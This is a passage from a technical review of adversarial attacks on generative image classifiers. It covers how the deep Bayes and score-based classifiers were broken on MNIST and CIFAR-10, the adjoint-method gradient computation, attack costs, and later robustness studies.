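Their results on images of airplanes and frogs were less encouraging. Another variant, GBY, kept only 29% of its labels at a perturbation limit of 0.1. The detector under attack, which tests the likelihood for the assigned label, caught fewer than 2% of the successful adversarial examples. Li and colleagues suspected that the attack had found a "hole" in the learned density, a region close to the model's surface where the likelihood was high but the label was wrong. They attributed this to measuring error pixel by pixel, which suits natural images poorly, and it was one reason they moved to VGG features.

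The paper explicitly did not claim robustness to all possible attacks. It also described how the VGG version might fail, with an attacker who has full access finding a tiny change to the pixels that brings the features close to those of a wrong class.

### How the attack took the defence apart

The deep Bayes classifier was one of thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020. They chose it because researchers had often suggested that the generative approach was more robust, and because its many parts made it hard to evaluate. They used the released code and models, and limited perturbations to an ℓ∞ norm of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

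They first noticed that very large perturbations (0.5 on MNIST, 25/255 on CIFAR-10) had not reduced the accuracy to zero. They guessed that the four terms were unlikely to be equally important, so an attack on a single term might be sufficient and easier to optimise. They also expected that an attack that fooled the classifier would need only slight changes to fool the detector.

Two standard remedies, more PGD steps and more latent samples, did not help. Random perturbations with many restarts are normally a poor attack, but they reduced accuracy on MNIST to below 50% after a few thousand trials.

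The result came mostly from randomness in the classifier, not from the perturbations. When the same clean test image was submitted several times, the classifier mislabeled it 5–10% of the time by chance. It used ten latent vectors, which are too few for a stable estimate. Because the formula averages exponentials, a single vector whose score is 5 units above the rest counts as much as about 150 of them, so one chance draw can produce a wrong label. An image with a 5% chance of error is more likely than not to be mislabeled at least once in fourteen submissions. Drawing more vectors would fix this but slow classification.

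Tramèr's group looked for perturbations that would work on nearly every draw, so that success would not depend on luck. They compared the four terms for the true label with those for the other labels, and only the label decoder's term, $\log p(y|z)$, differed meaningfully. The reconstruction error and the two density terms were nearly the same for every label.

This probably explains why earlier attacks had limited success. Terms that are equal for all labels would cancel in the comparison, but the classifier estimates them from separate random draws for each label, so their noise remains. An attack on the total score follows a gradient that mixes this noise with the one useful part.

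They ran ordinary PGD on the label term alone, maximising the cross-entropy of the true label, and averaged over 100 latent vectors instead of ten, which is essentially the EOT technique. They then tested the resulting images on the unmodified classifier, and its accuracy fell below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Although the attack ignored the KL detector, the detector caught only 20% of the altered images on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10.

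### Matching features to get past the detector

Attacking the detector directly by minimising the KL divergence failed, and it was slow because it requires the scores of all ten labels at every step. Tramèr's group succeeded by imitating another image instead of targeting a label. They took a clean image $x_t$ from a different class and perturbed $x$ until the label decoder's output was close to its output for $x_t$. If the two outputs match, everything computed from them also matches, so a detector should accept both images or reject both. On CIFAR-10 this attack defeated the classifier and the detector together 99% of the time.

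They then realised that they had missed something simpler. On CIFAR-10 the whole defence operates on VGG features, so it is enough to minimise

$$\|\phi(x') - \phi(x_t)\|_2^2$$

over altered images $x'$ within the allowed distance of $x$. This attack involves no latent vectors, no random draws and no likelihoods. Once the features of the altered horse are close enough to those of a real ship, the generative classifier receives practically the same input as for the ship and treats it accordingly, and so does every detector downstream. The attack succeeded every time. It is essentially the weakness that Li's group had described in their appendix.

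The MNIST classifier works on pixels, so this shortcut was not available. Each altered image fooled both the classifier and the detector on about 90% of random draws. The remaining failures may not reflect robustness, since the classifier also mislabels about 10% of clean images, and its noise can just as easily turn a wrong label back into the right one. To check, Tramèr's group fixed the random seed, which left clean accuracy unchanged, and maximised the label term until both the classifier and the detector were fooled, which raised the success rate to 100%.

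### What this leaves standing

GBZ's accuracy under attack, its detector and the claim that the two protect each other all failed within the limits for which Li's group had reported robustness. This also weakens the reasoning behind such claims, because Li's group had run more checks than most, including an adaptive attack of their own.

These attacks are much weaker evidence against the original argument, which was about comparing $p(x|y)$ across labels. Neither attack had to make an image of one class likely under the model of another. On CIFAR-10, the attack exploited the VGG network, a discriminative model with the usual vulnerability, and would have defeated almost any classifier built on those features. On MNIST, the classifier did model the pixels, but its decisions depended on a label decoder that is also discriminative.

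An attacker would have to do that to fool ABS, which has no label decoder or feature network. Its ℓ2 bounds hold against any attack if the latent search is accurate. Tramèr and colleagues did not attack ABS, and left whether their attacks would carry over to it as an exercise for the reader. Its 80% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 limit of 1.5 is therefore an upper bound from a careful but incomplete set of attacks. Its guaranteed distance averages 0.69, less than half of that limit.

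The early evidence showed little robustness under the ℓ∞ norm. Li and colleagues note that ABS has the same structure as one of their variants, in which the label influences both the latent vector and the image. PGD reduced that variant's accuracy on MNIST to 5.6% at a perturbation limit of 0.3, close to ABS's 8%, even though the two classifiers estimate the likelihood in quite different ways.

The early work could not test the argument properly on natural images because it lacked an accurate enough model of the pixels. ABS reached 54% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. The best generative classifier that Li's group mention is PixelCNN++, a much deeper network that predicts an image pixel by pixel, and it reached 72.4%.

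## How is an adversarial perturbation computed when the classifier solves a differential equation?

The score-based classifier was the first model of natural images accurate enough to test. It has no feature network or label decoder, so an attacker cannot use the shortcuts that broke the deep Bayes classifier and has to change the likelihoods instead. Zimmermann and colleagues attacked it with PGD, which required computing a gradient through the solution of a differential equation.

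### One step of the attack

For an image $x$ with true label $y$, a single PGD step runs as follows.

1. Solve the probability-flow ODE from image to noise once for each of the ten labels. This gives ten log-likelihoods $\ell_c(x) = \log p(x|c)$.
2. Turn them into probabilities with Bayes' rule, $p(c|x) = e^{\ell_c}/\sum_k e^{\ell_k}$.
3. Take the cross-entropy loss $L = -\log p(y|x)$.
4. Differentiate $L$ with respect to all 3,072 colour values.
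5. Step and project as in any PGD attack, then start again from the new image.

Only the fourth step is hard. Differentiating the loss through the softmax in step 2 gives

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{c\neq y} p(c|x)\left(\nabla_x \ell_c - \nabla_x \ell_y\right),$$

so the attack raises the likelihood of the wrong labels and lowers that of the true one, and each wrong label counts in proportion to its current probability.

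That weighting can make the gradient round to zero and stall the attack, the same problem Croce and Hein found in an overconfident network. If the best wrong label trails the true one by 0.05 bits per dimension, its probability is roughly $10^{-46}$, too small to represent in single precision, even though every $\nabla_x \ell_c$ is usable. An attacker can avoid the problem by dropping the softmax and maximising $\ell_c - \ell_y$ for the strongest wrong label.

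### The adjoint equation

The remaining step is to find $\nabla_x \ell_c$ for each label. *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Chen, Rubanova and colleagues, 2018) showed how to do this for any network that defines a differential equation, using the adjoint sensitivity method from 1960s control theory. This method solves a second differential equation backwards in time, from the noise to the image.

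Fix one label and leave it out of the notation. The image follows $dx/dt = \tilde f(x,t)$, and at time $t$ the part of the log-likelihood still to come is

$$\ell(t) = \log p_T(x(T)) + \int_t^T \nabla\cdot\tilde f(x(s),s)\,ds.$$

The adjoint state is the gradient of $\ell(t)$ with respect to the current position, $u(t) = \partial \ell(t)/\partial x(t)$. At the end of the path the remaining integral is zero, so $u(T) = \nabla \log p_T(x(T))$, which is $-x(T)$ when the noise is standard Gaussian. At the start, $u(0)$ is the gradient the attacker wants.

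To connect the two ends, take a very short interval $\varepsilon$. In that time the image moves to $x(t)+\varepsilon\tilde f$, and the integral collects $\varepsilon\,\nabla\cdot\tilde f$. Nudging $x(t)$ therefore has two effects: it shifts the later path, and it changes the divergence collected during the interval. Write $J$ for the Jacobian of the velocity, the matrix with entries $J_{ij} = \partial \tilde f_i/\partial x_j$. The chain rule then gives

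$$u(t) = (I+\varepsilon J)^\top u(t+\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\,\nabla_x(\nabla\cdot\tilde f).$$

Subtracting $u(t+\varepsilon)$, dividing by $\varepsilon$ and letting $\varepsilon$ go to zero yields the backward equation:

$$\frac{du}{dt} = -J^\top u - \nabla_x(\nabla\cdot\tilde f).$$

The first term is ordinary backpropagation in continuous time. The second appears because the log-likelihood accumulates along the path. The survey *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026) gives the general rule that any such running total adds a source term of this kind.

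This second term makes the attack expensive. The velocity is $\tilde f = f - \tfrac12 g^2 s_\theta$, where the drift $f$ is linear in the image, so its divergence is the same for every image and has no gradient. What is left is

$$\nabla_x(\nabla\cdot\tilde f) = -\tfrac12 g(t)^2\,\nabla_x \sum_i \frac{\partial s_{\theta,i}}{\partial x_i}.$$

The divergence already contains first derivatives of the score network, and its gradient contains second derivatives.

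A one-dimensional flow shows how much the term can matter. Let $dx/dt = x^2/2$ from time 0 to 1, starting at $x=1$. The solution, $x(t) = 1/(1-t/2)$, ends at 2, so $u(1)=-2$. The Jacobian and the divergence both equal $x$, so the backward equation is $du/dt = -xu-1$. Solving it back to time 0 gives $u(0)=-6$. Without the term, which is the final $-1$ here, the answer would be $-8$.

Since $\ell(t)$ is the model's log-density at time $t$, the adjoint state $u(t)$ is the score of that density. If the network had learned the score perfectly, $u(0)$ would equal the network's output for the clean image, and an attacker could get the gradient without solving the differential equation. For a real network, $u(0)$ and the output differ. The classifier's decision depends on the ODE density, so the attack needs the gradient that the adjoint gives.

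### Products instead of matrices

Taken literally, the backward equation is out of reach. $J$ has more than nine million entries, and the array of all second derivatives has about 29 billion. But the equation only uses products of these arrays with vectors, and automatic differentiation can compute such products directly. For the first term,

$$J^\top u = \nabla_x\left(u^\top \tilde f(x,t)\right),$$

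with $u$ held constant during the differentiation. This takes about as long as evaluating $\tilde f$ itself.

The divergence is the trace of $J$, and the random estimate of it that Song's group used goes by the name of Hutchinson's estimator. Averaged over $n$ random vectors, it reads

$$\mathrm{tr}(J) = \mathbb{E}\left[v^\top J v\right] \approx \frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n v_k^\top J v_k.$$

It works because $v^\top J v = \sum_{ij} J_{ij}v_iv_j$, and with identity covariance the average of $v_iv_j$ is 1 when $i=j$ and 0 otherwise.

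To differentiate the estimate, define a single number $F(x) = v^\top\tilde f(x,t)$. Its gradient is $J^\top v$, and the product of that gradient with $v$ is exactly $v^\top J v$. Hence

$$\nabla_x\left(v^\top J v\right) = \nabla_x\left(v^\top\nabla_x F\right) = Hv,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of $F$, the matrix of its second derivatives. The right-hand side is a Hessian-vector product. One differentiates $F$, multiplies the result by $v$, and differentiates again, without ever writing down $H$. If $F = x_1^2x_2$ and $v=(1,1)$, for instance, the first differentiation and multiplication give $2x_1x_2+x_1^2$, and the second differentiation gives $(2x_2+2x_1,\;2x_1)$. Multiplying the full Hessian by $v$ gives the same two numbers.

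Zimmermann's group implemented these products in JAX, a library for automatic differentiation. With $n$ random vectors, the equation they needed to solve becomes

$$\frac{du}{dt} = -J^\top u - \frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n H_kv_k.$$

### Noise in the likelihood

A small matrix shows how the trace estimate goes wrong. Take

$$J = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathrm{tr}(J)=3.$$

If each entry of $v$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the estimate is 4 when the signs agree and 2 when they differ. The average is right, but no single draw is. With random signs, only the off-diagonal entries cause error. *Hutchinson's Estimator is Bad at Kronecker-Trace-Estimation* (2023) gives the variance for a general matrix as

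$$\mathrm{Var}\left[v^\top J v\right] = 2\sum_{i\neq j}\hat J_{ij}^2, \qquad \hat J = \tfrac12(J+J^\top),$$

which is 1 in this example. Gaussian vectors add error from the diagonal as well, and by the formula in *Randomized Matrix-free Trace and Log-Determinant Estimators* (2016) their variance here would be 11.

Averaging over $n$ draws divides the variance by $n$, so the typical error shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$. Zimmermann and colleagues used 30 draws for the likelihoods they report and 10 for the attack, so the typical error is about 1.7 times as large during the attack. They found that 10 draws gave almost the maximum accuracy on clean images, but the likelihood estimates converged very slowly. Using the same random vectors for all ten labels should help, since part of the error then cancels when the classifier compares the labels' likelihoods.

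Better estimators exist for some cases. *Optimal Stochastic Trace Estimation in Generative Modeling* (2025) reports that an estimator called Hutch++ made training faster on two-dimensional toy data. But *Dynamic Trace Estimation* (2021) states that no known method improves on Hutchinson's rate for matrices without special structure.

The random vectors must stay fixed while the solver runs. An adaptive solver chooses its step size by comparing two approximations of different accuracy, and drawing a new $v$ at every evaluation would make them disagree however small the step. *FFJORD* (Grathwohl, Chen and colleagues, 2018) draws $v$ once and keeps it for the entire solve, which leaves the estimate unbiased.

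Dequantisation is a second source of randomness: the classifier adds uniform noise to the colour values before computing the likelihood. The noise is at most 1/256, which is small next to the attacker's 8/255, and it does not favour any label, but it makes each evaluation of the same picture start from a slightly different point. An attacker can again use EOT, averaging the gradient over several draws, which increases the computation in proportion to the number of draws.

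### Errors from the solver

Zimmermann's group solved the ODE with a Runge-Kutta method at absolute and relative tolerances of $10^{-5}$. These tolerances limit the estimated error of each step, but the total error over the path can be larger. The group also started at $t = 10^{-5}$ instead of 0 for numerical stability, since the score can grow without bound as the noise approaches zero.

A subtler error comes from the backward solve, which needs the image's position $x(t)$ at every moment. To save memory, Chen, Rubanova and colleagues store only the end point of the path and recompute $x(t)$ by solving backwards from it, together with the adjoint state. The recomputed path can drift away from the original, and the gradient is then partly computed along the wrong path.

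Gholami, Keutzer and Biros (2019), in *ANODE*, illustrate the danger with the equation $dz/dt = -100z$. Solving it forwards for one unit of time is easy because errors shrink along with $z$. Solving it backwards multiplies errors by $e^{100}$, and getting both directions right to within 1% took about 200,000 steps. With −10,000 in place of −100, the reversal is impossible in double precision. Zhuang, Dvornek and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Checkpoint Adjoint Method for Gradient Estimation in Neural ODE*, find that, in general, the leading errors of the two solves cancel only if the flow leaves every input unchanged.

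The failures also occur outside toy equations. In *Physics-Informed Neural ODEs with Scale-Aware Residuals for Learning Stiff Biophysical Dynamics* (2025), a network trained to reproduce a nerve cell's spikes produced flat lines beyond its training window when the backward solve recomputed the path, but worked when the path was interpolated. Chen, Rubanova and colleagues, however, did not find drift a practical problem, and informally checked that reversing their flows recovered the starting points.

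A diffusion model is probably one of the milder cases. If a class of images varies in some direction with a standard deviation of 0.01, the flow must stretch that direction about a hundredfold to turn it into standard noise. Running the flow backwards shrinks errors in that direction by the same factor, whereas running $dz/dt=-100z$ backwards makes them grow. Drift can still build up in directions that the forward flow compresses, and this argument treats the class as a single Gaussian, so the error still needs to be checked.

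A wrong gradient can hide adversarial examples, but it does not produce false successes, because the attacker always tests the altered image on the real classifier. Defences that clean images with a score model pose the same difficulty. Noise in the likelihoods can produce false successes, as it did with the deep Bayes classifier, if the attack stops at the first wrong label.

### Checking the gradient with finite differences

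The simplest test of a gradient is to move the input slightly and see whether the output changes as predicted. For a small step $h$ in a direction $d$, the central difference should satisfy

$$\frac{\ell(x+hd)-\ell(x-hd)}{2h} \approx d^\top u(0).$$

In the example with $dx/dt = x^2/2$, the log-likelihood has a closed form. Apart from a constant, it is

$$\ell(x) = -\frac12\left(\frac{x}{1-x/2}\right)^2 - 2\ln\left(1-\frac x2\right).$$

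With $h=0.01$, the value is −0.67523 at $x=1.01$ and −0.55518 at $x=0.99$. The difference divided by 0.02 is −6.002. This agrees with the full adjoint result of −6 and shows that the −8 from the version without the divergence term is wrong.

Zimmermann and colleagues verified their implementation by comparing it with finite differences. On images, the step size for this check must be chosen carefully. If each log-likelihood has an error of up to $10^{-5}$, a step of 0.01 produces an error of at most 0.001 in the quotient. A step of $10^{-6}$ produces an error of up to 10, which could hide the −6 in the example. If the step is too large, the quotient reflects the function's curvature as well as its slope.

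Both evaluations must also use the same random vectors and dequantisation noise. If fresh draws changed the estimated log-likelihood by about 1 unit, the quotient at $h=0.01$ would be off by about 70.

Checking every colour value separately would take 6,144 likelihood evaluations per image and label, which also makes finite differences impractical for the whole attack. Checking a few random directions is enough to catch most mistakes, since a missing term is unlikely to be perpendicular to all of them.

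A gradient can pass the finite-difference check and still be useless for the attack. Where rounding has flattened the cross-entropy, the finite difference and the computed gradient are both zero, so they agree but give the attack no direction to follow. Checking each log-likelihood $\ell_c$ separately, before the softmax, is safer.

### Storing the path instead

Instead of using the adjoint method, one can backpropagate through the numerical solver's sequence of operations, as through the layers of a deep network. This gives the exact derivative of the solver's output, up to rounding, but requires storing the network's internal values at every step. With an adaptive solver, a naive implementation also backpropagates through the rejected trial steps. Zhuang and colleagues warn that the extra depth can make gradients vanish or explode.

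Gradient checkpointing saves memory by storing only some positions along the path during the forward solve. The backward pass then recomputes the positions in between as needed. With 100 steps, one could store every tenth position and recompute ten steps at a time, which adds roughly one forward pass of computation. Gholami and colleagues trace the technique back to older work on large simulations, which also worked out which positions are best to store under a fixed memory budget.

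| Method | Memory | Time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjoint with recomputed path | Does not grow with the number of steps | One forward and one backward solve | Suffers if the path drifts |
| Backpropagation through stored steps | Internal values of the network at every step | Usually fastest, if it fits in memory | Exact for the steps taken |
| Checkpointing | Stored positions, plus the internal values for one stretch | About one extra forward pass | Exact for the steps taken |

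*Learning Networked Dynamical Systems via Neural ODE-based Graph Structure Inference* (2026) compared the adjoint method with direct backpropagation on a simulated system of 100 connected particles. The adjoint method took 5.4 seconds per round of training and used 1.9 gigabytes of memory. Direct backpropagation took 3.5 seconds but used nearly 16 gigabytes, and in another setting it ran out of memory.

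The backward solve can need fewer or more network evaluations than the forward solve. Chen, Rubanova and colleagues first reported that it needed half as many, then corrected the ratio to about 0.8 after a replication team found a bug in their logging. In one setting of the particle experiment, it needed three times as many.

Checkpointing looks like the better choice for the score-based classifier. Each position on the path is an image of 3,072 numbers, or about 12 kilobytes in single precision, so storing a few hundred of them takes only a few megabytes. Most of the memory goes to the internal values of the 67-million-parameter network, and checkpointing at every step keeps these for only one step at a time. Because the backward pass uses the stored positions, the path cannot drift. *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* also recommends backpropagating through the solver steps with checkpointing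 for most practical purposes. Another option is a solver with exactly reversible steps. *Efficient, Accurate and Stable Gradients for Neural ODEs* (2024) reports that such solvers use less memory and time than checkpointing when training neural ODEs.

### What the attack costs

According to Zimmermann and colleagues, one forward and backward pass took about 90 minutes on an NVIDIA V100, a data-centre graphics processor. It is slow because each image must be evaluated for ten labels, with ten random vectors per label, and the solver evaluates the network many times along each path. The backward pass also requires second derivatives.

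PGD repeats the pass at every step. Forty steps would take

$$40 \times 1.5\text{ hours} = 60\text{ hours}$$

for one batch of images. The paper states neither the number of steps nor the size of a batch, so the total is uncertain. The attack covered 216 images. If they all fitted into one batch, 60 hours would suffice for one of the two perturbation norms. With batches of 36, the same attack would take 360 hours, or 15 days. Training the model had taken about five days on two such processors, which is 240 processor-hours.

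An attacker can reduce this computation somewhat. Wrong labels with negligible probability contribute nothing to the gradient, so the backward solve is often needed for only two of the ten labels, the true one and the most likely wrong one. But a more thorough attack that averages 20 gradients per step, as Croce and Hein do for randomised defences, would increase the 60 hours to 50 days. Even without averaging, running the 40-step attack on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in batches of 216 would take almost four months on a single V100.

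## What happened to the score-based classifier on CIFAR-10?

Zimmermann and colleagues trained a single network of 67 million parameters, with the label as an extra input, to make the training images as likely as possible. The objective did not reward correct classification, but the resulting classifier still labelled 95.04% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. A WideResNet, a common type of discriminative network that the group trained for comparison, reached 95.42%. The difference of 38 images in 10,000 is small enough to be sampling error.

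### Accuracy and likelihood together

Earlier generative classifiers had done worse, and the more accurate ones did not always have the better likelihoods. Zimmermann's group list these results for CIFAR-10, where fewer bits per dimension mean a higher likelihood:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Invertible network | 67.30% | 4.34 |
| GLOW | 84.00% | 3.53 |
| Normalizing flow | 89.73% | 5.25 |
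| Joint Energy Model | 92.90% | not available |
| Score-based generative classifier | 95.04% | 3.11 |

The first three models are normalizing flows, networks that turn an image into noise through a fixed series of reversible steps. The most accurate of them has the worst likelihood. Three models are weak evidence of a trend, though, and the invertible network is worse than GLOW on both measures. Zimmermann and colleagues also cite work on MNIST in which enlarging the latent vector of a variational autoencoder raised the likelihood and lowered the accuracy.

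There is a good reason to expect such a trade-off. Knowing the label of an image can save only so many bits in describing it. With ten equally common classes, the average saving is at most

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 p(x|y) - \log_2 p(x)\right] \le \log_2 10 \approx 3.32 \text{ bits}.$$

At 3.11 bits per dimension, a whole image takes about 9,550 bits. A model that ignores the label altogether therefore loses about 0.001 bits per dimension at most, and training for likelihood gives it almost no reason to use the label. (The gap between the right label and a particular wrong one can be much larger than 3.32 bits. The limit applies to the average gain over not knowing the label.)

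The usual remedy was to add a training term that rewards correct classification. Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025), in *Your VAR Model Is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, note that this made the classifiers more accurate but worse at generating images. The score-based classifier needed no such term. It beat the earlier models on accuracy, and also on likelihood for those whose likelihood is listed in the table. Zimmermann's group did not isolate the cause, but it may be that a denoiser is trained much of the time on images so noisy that the label is one of the few clues left.

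Improving the likelihood did not by itself improve classification accuracy. A deeper network improved the likelihood from 3.11 to 3.08 bits per dimension, but the accuracy stayed the same. The improvement is worth about 92 bits per image, nearly 28 times the most the label could contribute on average, so it must have come almost entirely from details unrelated to the class. The best density model of the time reached 2.49 bits per dimension, so there was still plenty of room for this kind of improvement.

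### Blur, fog and noise

On CIFAR-10-C, the collection of common corruptions, the score-based classifier looked slightly better than the WideResNet. Its lead disappeared once Zimmermann and colleagues left out the three noise corruptions (Gaussian, shot and impulse noise):

| Classifier | Clean images | All corruptions | Without noise corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 95.42% | 74.42% | 80.21% |
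| Score-based generative classifier | 95.04% | 76.24% | 75.71% |

(The group's project page gives 74.72% instead of 74.42%, which makes little difference.)

If the first average covers the benchmark's 15 standard corruption types, the two averages imply that the WideResNet labelled about 51% of the noisy images correctly and the score-based classifier about 78%. That makes the score-based classifier about 27 points better on noise, but it was 4.5 points worse on everything else.

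To save computation, the group tested the score-based classifier on a random tenth of the corrupted images. If they used the same 1,000 photographs for every corruption, sampling error could be around one percentage point. The overall lead of 1.8 points would then be weak evidence of a real difference, but the 27-point lead on noise is far too large to be due to chance.

One would expect the score-based classifier to handle noise better than the WideResNet, because it learned from noisy images, whereas the WideResNet was trained with only the tiny amount of noise that dequantisation adds. Noise also lowers the likelihood under all ten labels, and since the classification depends only on the differences between them, most of that drop cancels.

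Unlike added noise, fog, blur and JPEG compression remove detail from an image. Zimmermann and colleagues found that several such corruptions lowered accuracy but raised the likelihood. They suggest that this is because natural images contain much more coarse structure than fine structure. Smoothing an image increases that imbalance and makes each pixel easier to predict from its neighbours, whatever the label.

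The improvement is therefore hard to credit to generative classification itself. A fairer comparison would have trained the WideResNet on the same noise. Data augmentation (training on artificially altered copies of the images) also made a much bigger difference than the choice between a generative and a discriminative classifier. Two discriminative networks with elaborate augmentation reached 89.09% and 92.17% over all corruptions. In preliminary experiments, more augmentation brought the score-based classifier to about 83%.

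### Every attacked image

Zimmermann's group then ran the PGD attack on 216 images, computing the gradients with the adjoint method. The classifier mislabelled all of them (0.00% robust accuracy), both with changes of at most 8/255 under the ℓ∞ norm and with changes of at most 0.5 under the ℓ2 norm.

The sample is small, but a result this extreme does not need a large one. Suppose that a share $p$ of all test images could withstand the attack. The chance that 216 randomly chosen images would include none of them is $(1-p)^{216}$, which falls to 5% when

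$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/216} \approx 0.014.$$

With 95% confidence, the attack would leave at most about 1.4% of the test images correctly labelled. Since clean accuracy was 95%, the classifier probably mislabelled around 11 of the 216 images before the attack, so the attack had to change about 205.

Random error in the likelihoods cannot explain much of this, even though the attack used fewer random vectors than the tests on clean images. Chance might have produced a few wrong labels, but it is very unlikely to have done so in all 216 cases and under both norms.

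### What the paper leaves out

Zimmermann and colleagues do not state how many steps PGD took or how often it restarted from a new random point. These omissions would be serious if the attack had failed, because readers would need both numbers to judge whether the attacker had made a real effort. A single tiny step leaves almost any classifier with a robust accuracy close to 95%.

A successful attack is much easier to trust than a failed one, because each altered image is a counterexample however the attacker found it, provided the change is within the limit and the label is wrong. A mistake in the limit could still invalidate the result, for example if the code measured colour values on a different scale and allowed changes twice as large as stated. The group used Foolbox, a standard library of attacks, which makes such a mistake less likely but does not rule it out.

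A more important gap is that the group tested only one perturbation size per norm. A classifier with zero accuracy at 8/255 might already fail at 1/255, or it might stay accurate up to 7/255. Measuring accuracy at several perturbation sizes would have shown which.

The same gap affects the comparison with ordinary networks. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that their classifier has no advantage over discriminative ones against worst-case shifts, but they did not report an attack on the WideResNet. Ordinary networks usually score close to zero at these limits too, and two classifiers that both score zero may still differ in how large a change it takes to fool them. The experiment therefore shows that the score-based classifier is not robust at the standard limits, but not whether it is any harder to fool than a WideResNet.

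The one row that the group offer for reference also seems to contain an error. It lists an adversarially trained WideResNet from Rebuffi and colleagues with a robust accuracy of 82.32% under ℓ∞ and 66.56% under ℓ2, and the two numbers are almost certainly swapped. RobustBench, the public ranking, lists a closely related model from the same work at 64.58% under ℓ∞. Chen, Dong and colleagues later tested two other models by Rebuffi's group and measured 63.28% under ℓ∞ for one and 81.05% under ℓ2 for the other. They also gave 70.90% as the best ℓ∞ result that adversarial training had achieved by the time of their paper, so 82.32% in 2021 would be very strange.

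The row probably also mixes two networks. Chen, Dong and colleagues tested two models from Rebuffi's group, one trained against ℓ∞ attacks and the other against ℓ2 attacks. The first reached only 64.65% under ℓ2 attacks and the second only 49.41% under ℓ∞ attacks, so a single network is unlikely to account for both figures in the row. The project page of Zimmermann and colleagues repeats the row's figures. The table's reference values are wrong, but this does not affect the zeros for the score-based classifier.

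### Has anyone repeated the attack?

Chen, Dong and colleagues also report results for the score-based classifier, with 95.04% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy under both norms. The clean accuracy must come from the original paper, because they evaluated their own method on 512 test images, and no whole number of correct answers out of 512 gives 95.04% (486 gives 94.92% and 487 gives 95.12%). These results should therefore not be counted as an independent confirmation.

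The zeros could come from there too, since zero correct answers out of either 216 or 512 is 0%. The Joint Energy Model's clean accuracy of 92.90% is also impossible with 512 images and matches the figure in the older table. But its robust accuracies, 8.20% under ℓ∞ and 26.37% under ℓ2, are exactly what 42 and 135 correct answers out of 512 would give. So for at least one of the older classifiers, Chen's group seem to have copied the clean accuracy and measured the robust ones.

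Two other details suggest that they had the score-based classifier running. They give a computing time of 15.78 seconds for it, although they left the time blank for some methods they had trouble replicating. They also list 0.00% under StAdv, an attack that slightly bends the image instead of changing its colour values. Zimmermann's group never ran StAdv, so they cannot have copied this number from that group.

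However, the main text doesn't describe an attack made for this classifier or how its gradients were obtained. Without that information, I would not count the two zeros as a replication, and they are not needed to establish that the original attack succeeded.

### Later results under average shift

Since 2021, generative classifiers have done well on a range of unusual images, but this does not show that the early failure is out of date. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, turned three text-to-image models into classifiers. For the two diffusion models, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, they added noise to an image and checked which class name in a text prompt led to the best reconstruction. They tested the classifiers on 17 datasets of sketches, silhouettes, blurred pictures and other distorted images.

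Imagen labelled 71% of these images correctly and Stable Diffusion 69%, close to human accuracy, though neither model was trained to classify. A very large discriminative network did better, at 80%. The generative classifiers stood out more for relying on shape over texture. When an object's shape suggested one class and its texture another, as in a picture of a dog with the texture of a clock, Imagen's decisions followed the shape 99% of the time, compared with 96% for people and 21% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

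Jaini and colleagues suspected that the noise in diffusion training was partly responsible. To test this, they trained a ResNet-50 with diffusion-style noise, the kind of control that the CIFAR-10-C comparison lacked. Its preference for shape rose from 21% to 57%, but its accuracy on the 17 datasets rose only from 56% to 57%. When they also added the noise at test time, the preference for shape reached 78% and the accuracy dropped to 43%. So noise can make a discriminative network rely more on shape, as people do, without making it noticeably more accurate on distorted images.

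*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) studies a different kind of shift. In many datasets, an incidental feature usually accompanies the label. The Waterbirds benchmark, for instance, mostly shows water birds against water and land birds against land. A discriminative network can classify most training images correctly from the background alone and then has little left to learn from them, whereas a generative classifier also has to model the bird.

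On Waterbirds, the diffusion-based classifier reached 79.4% accuracy on the group of images where it did worst, while the best discriminative method tested reached 32.9%. It also led on the other four benchmarks, though on one by only half a percentage point. In a simplified Gaussian model, the generative method did better than the discriminative one when the genuine feature was reliable but worse when that feature was noisier, so the advantage depends on the data.

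Chen, Inouye and Gao built a classifier on an autoregressive image model, which generates a picture piece by piece, from coarse to fine, without denoising. On sketches of ImageNet objects it scored 34.0%, against 53.7% for a diffusion classifier and 45.5% for a ResNet-50. They conclude that the robustness reported for diffusion classifiers probably comes from the denoising training rather than the generative approach itself. This fits the pattern on CIFAR-10-C, although their test used only ten images per class.

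None of these studies measured worst-case robustness. The researchers tested every classifier on the same images, fixed in advance, and didn't search for the changes that would most reduce a particular model's accuracy. Chen, Inouye and Gao write of "adversarial shifts" in the ImageNet-A dataset, but its images are natural photographs that ordinary networks tend to misclassify, with no perturbation computed against the classifier under test.

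The score-based classifier correctly classified roughly 78% of visibly noisy images but none of the 216 images that the group deliberately altered.

Even so, Li and colleagues cite Zimmermann's 2021 paper for the opposite of what it found. Their review of earlier work lists it among the papers that found generative classifiers to improve adversarial robustness. They then caution that adversarial robustness does not carry over to other kinds of shift.

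## Why do good likelihoods not give robust labels?

A label accounts for at most 3.32 of the roughly 9,550 bits that describe a CIFAR-10 image, so a model can reach a nearly optimal likelihood and still classify at random.

Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, derive this from the training objective. Maximum-likelihood training on labelled images minimises the average of $-\log p(x,y)$, which splits into two costs:

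$$\mathbb{E}[-\log p(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}[-\log p(x)] + \mathbb{E}[-\log p(y|x)].$$

The negative log-likelihood $-\log p(x, y)$ of an image $x$ and its label $y$ is the sum of $-\log p(x)$, which measures how well the model predicts the image, and $-\log p(y \mid x)$, which measures how well it predicts the label given the image. If a model gives all $C$ labels the same probability, the second term is exactly $\log C$, so learning the labels can reduce the sum by at most $\log C$.

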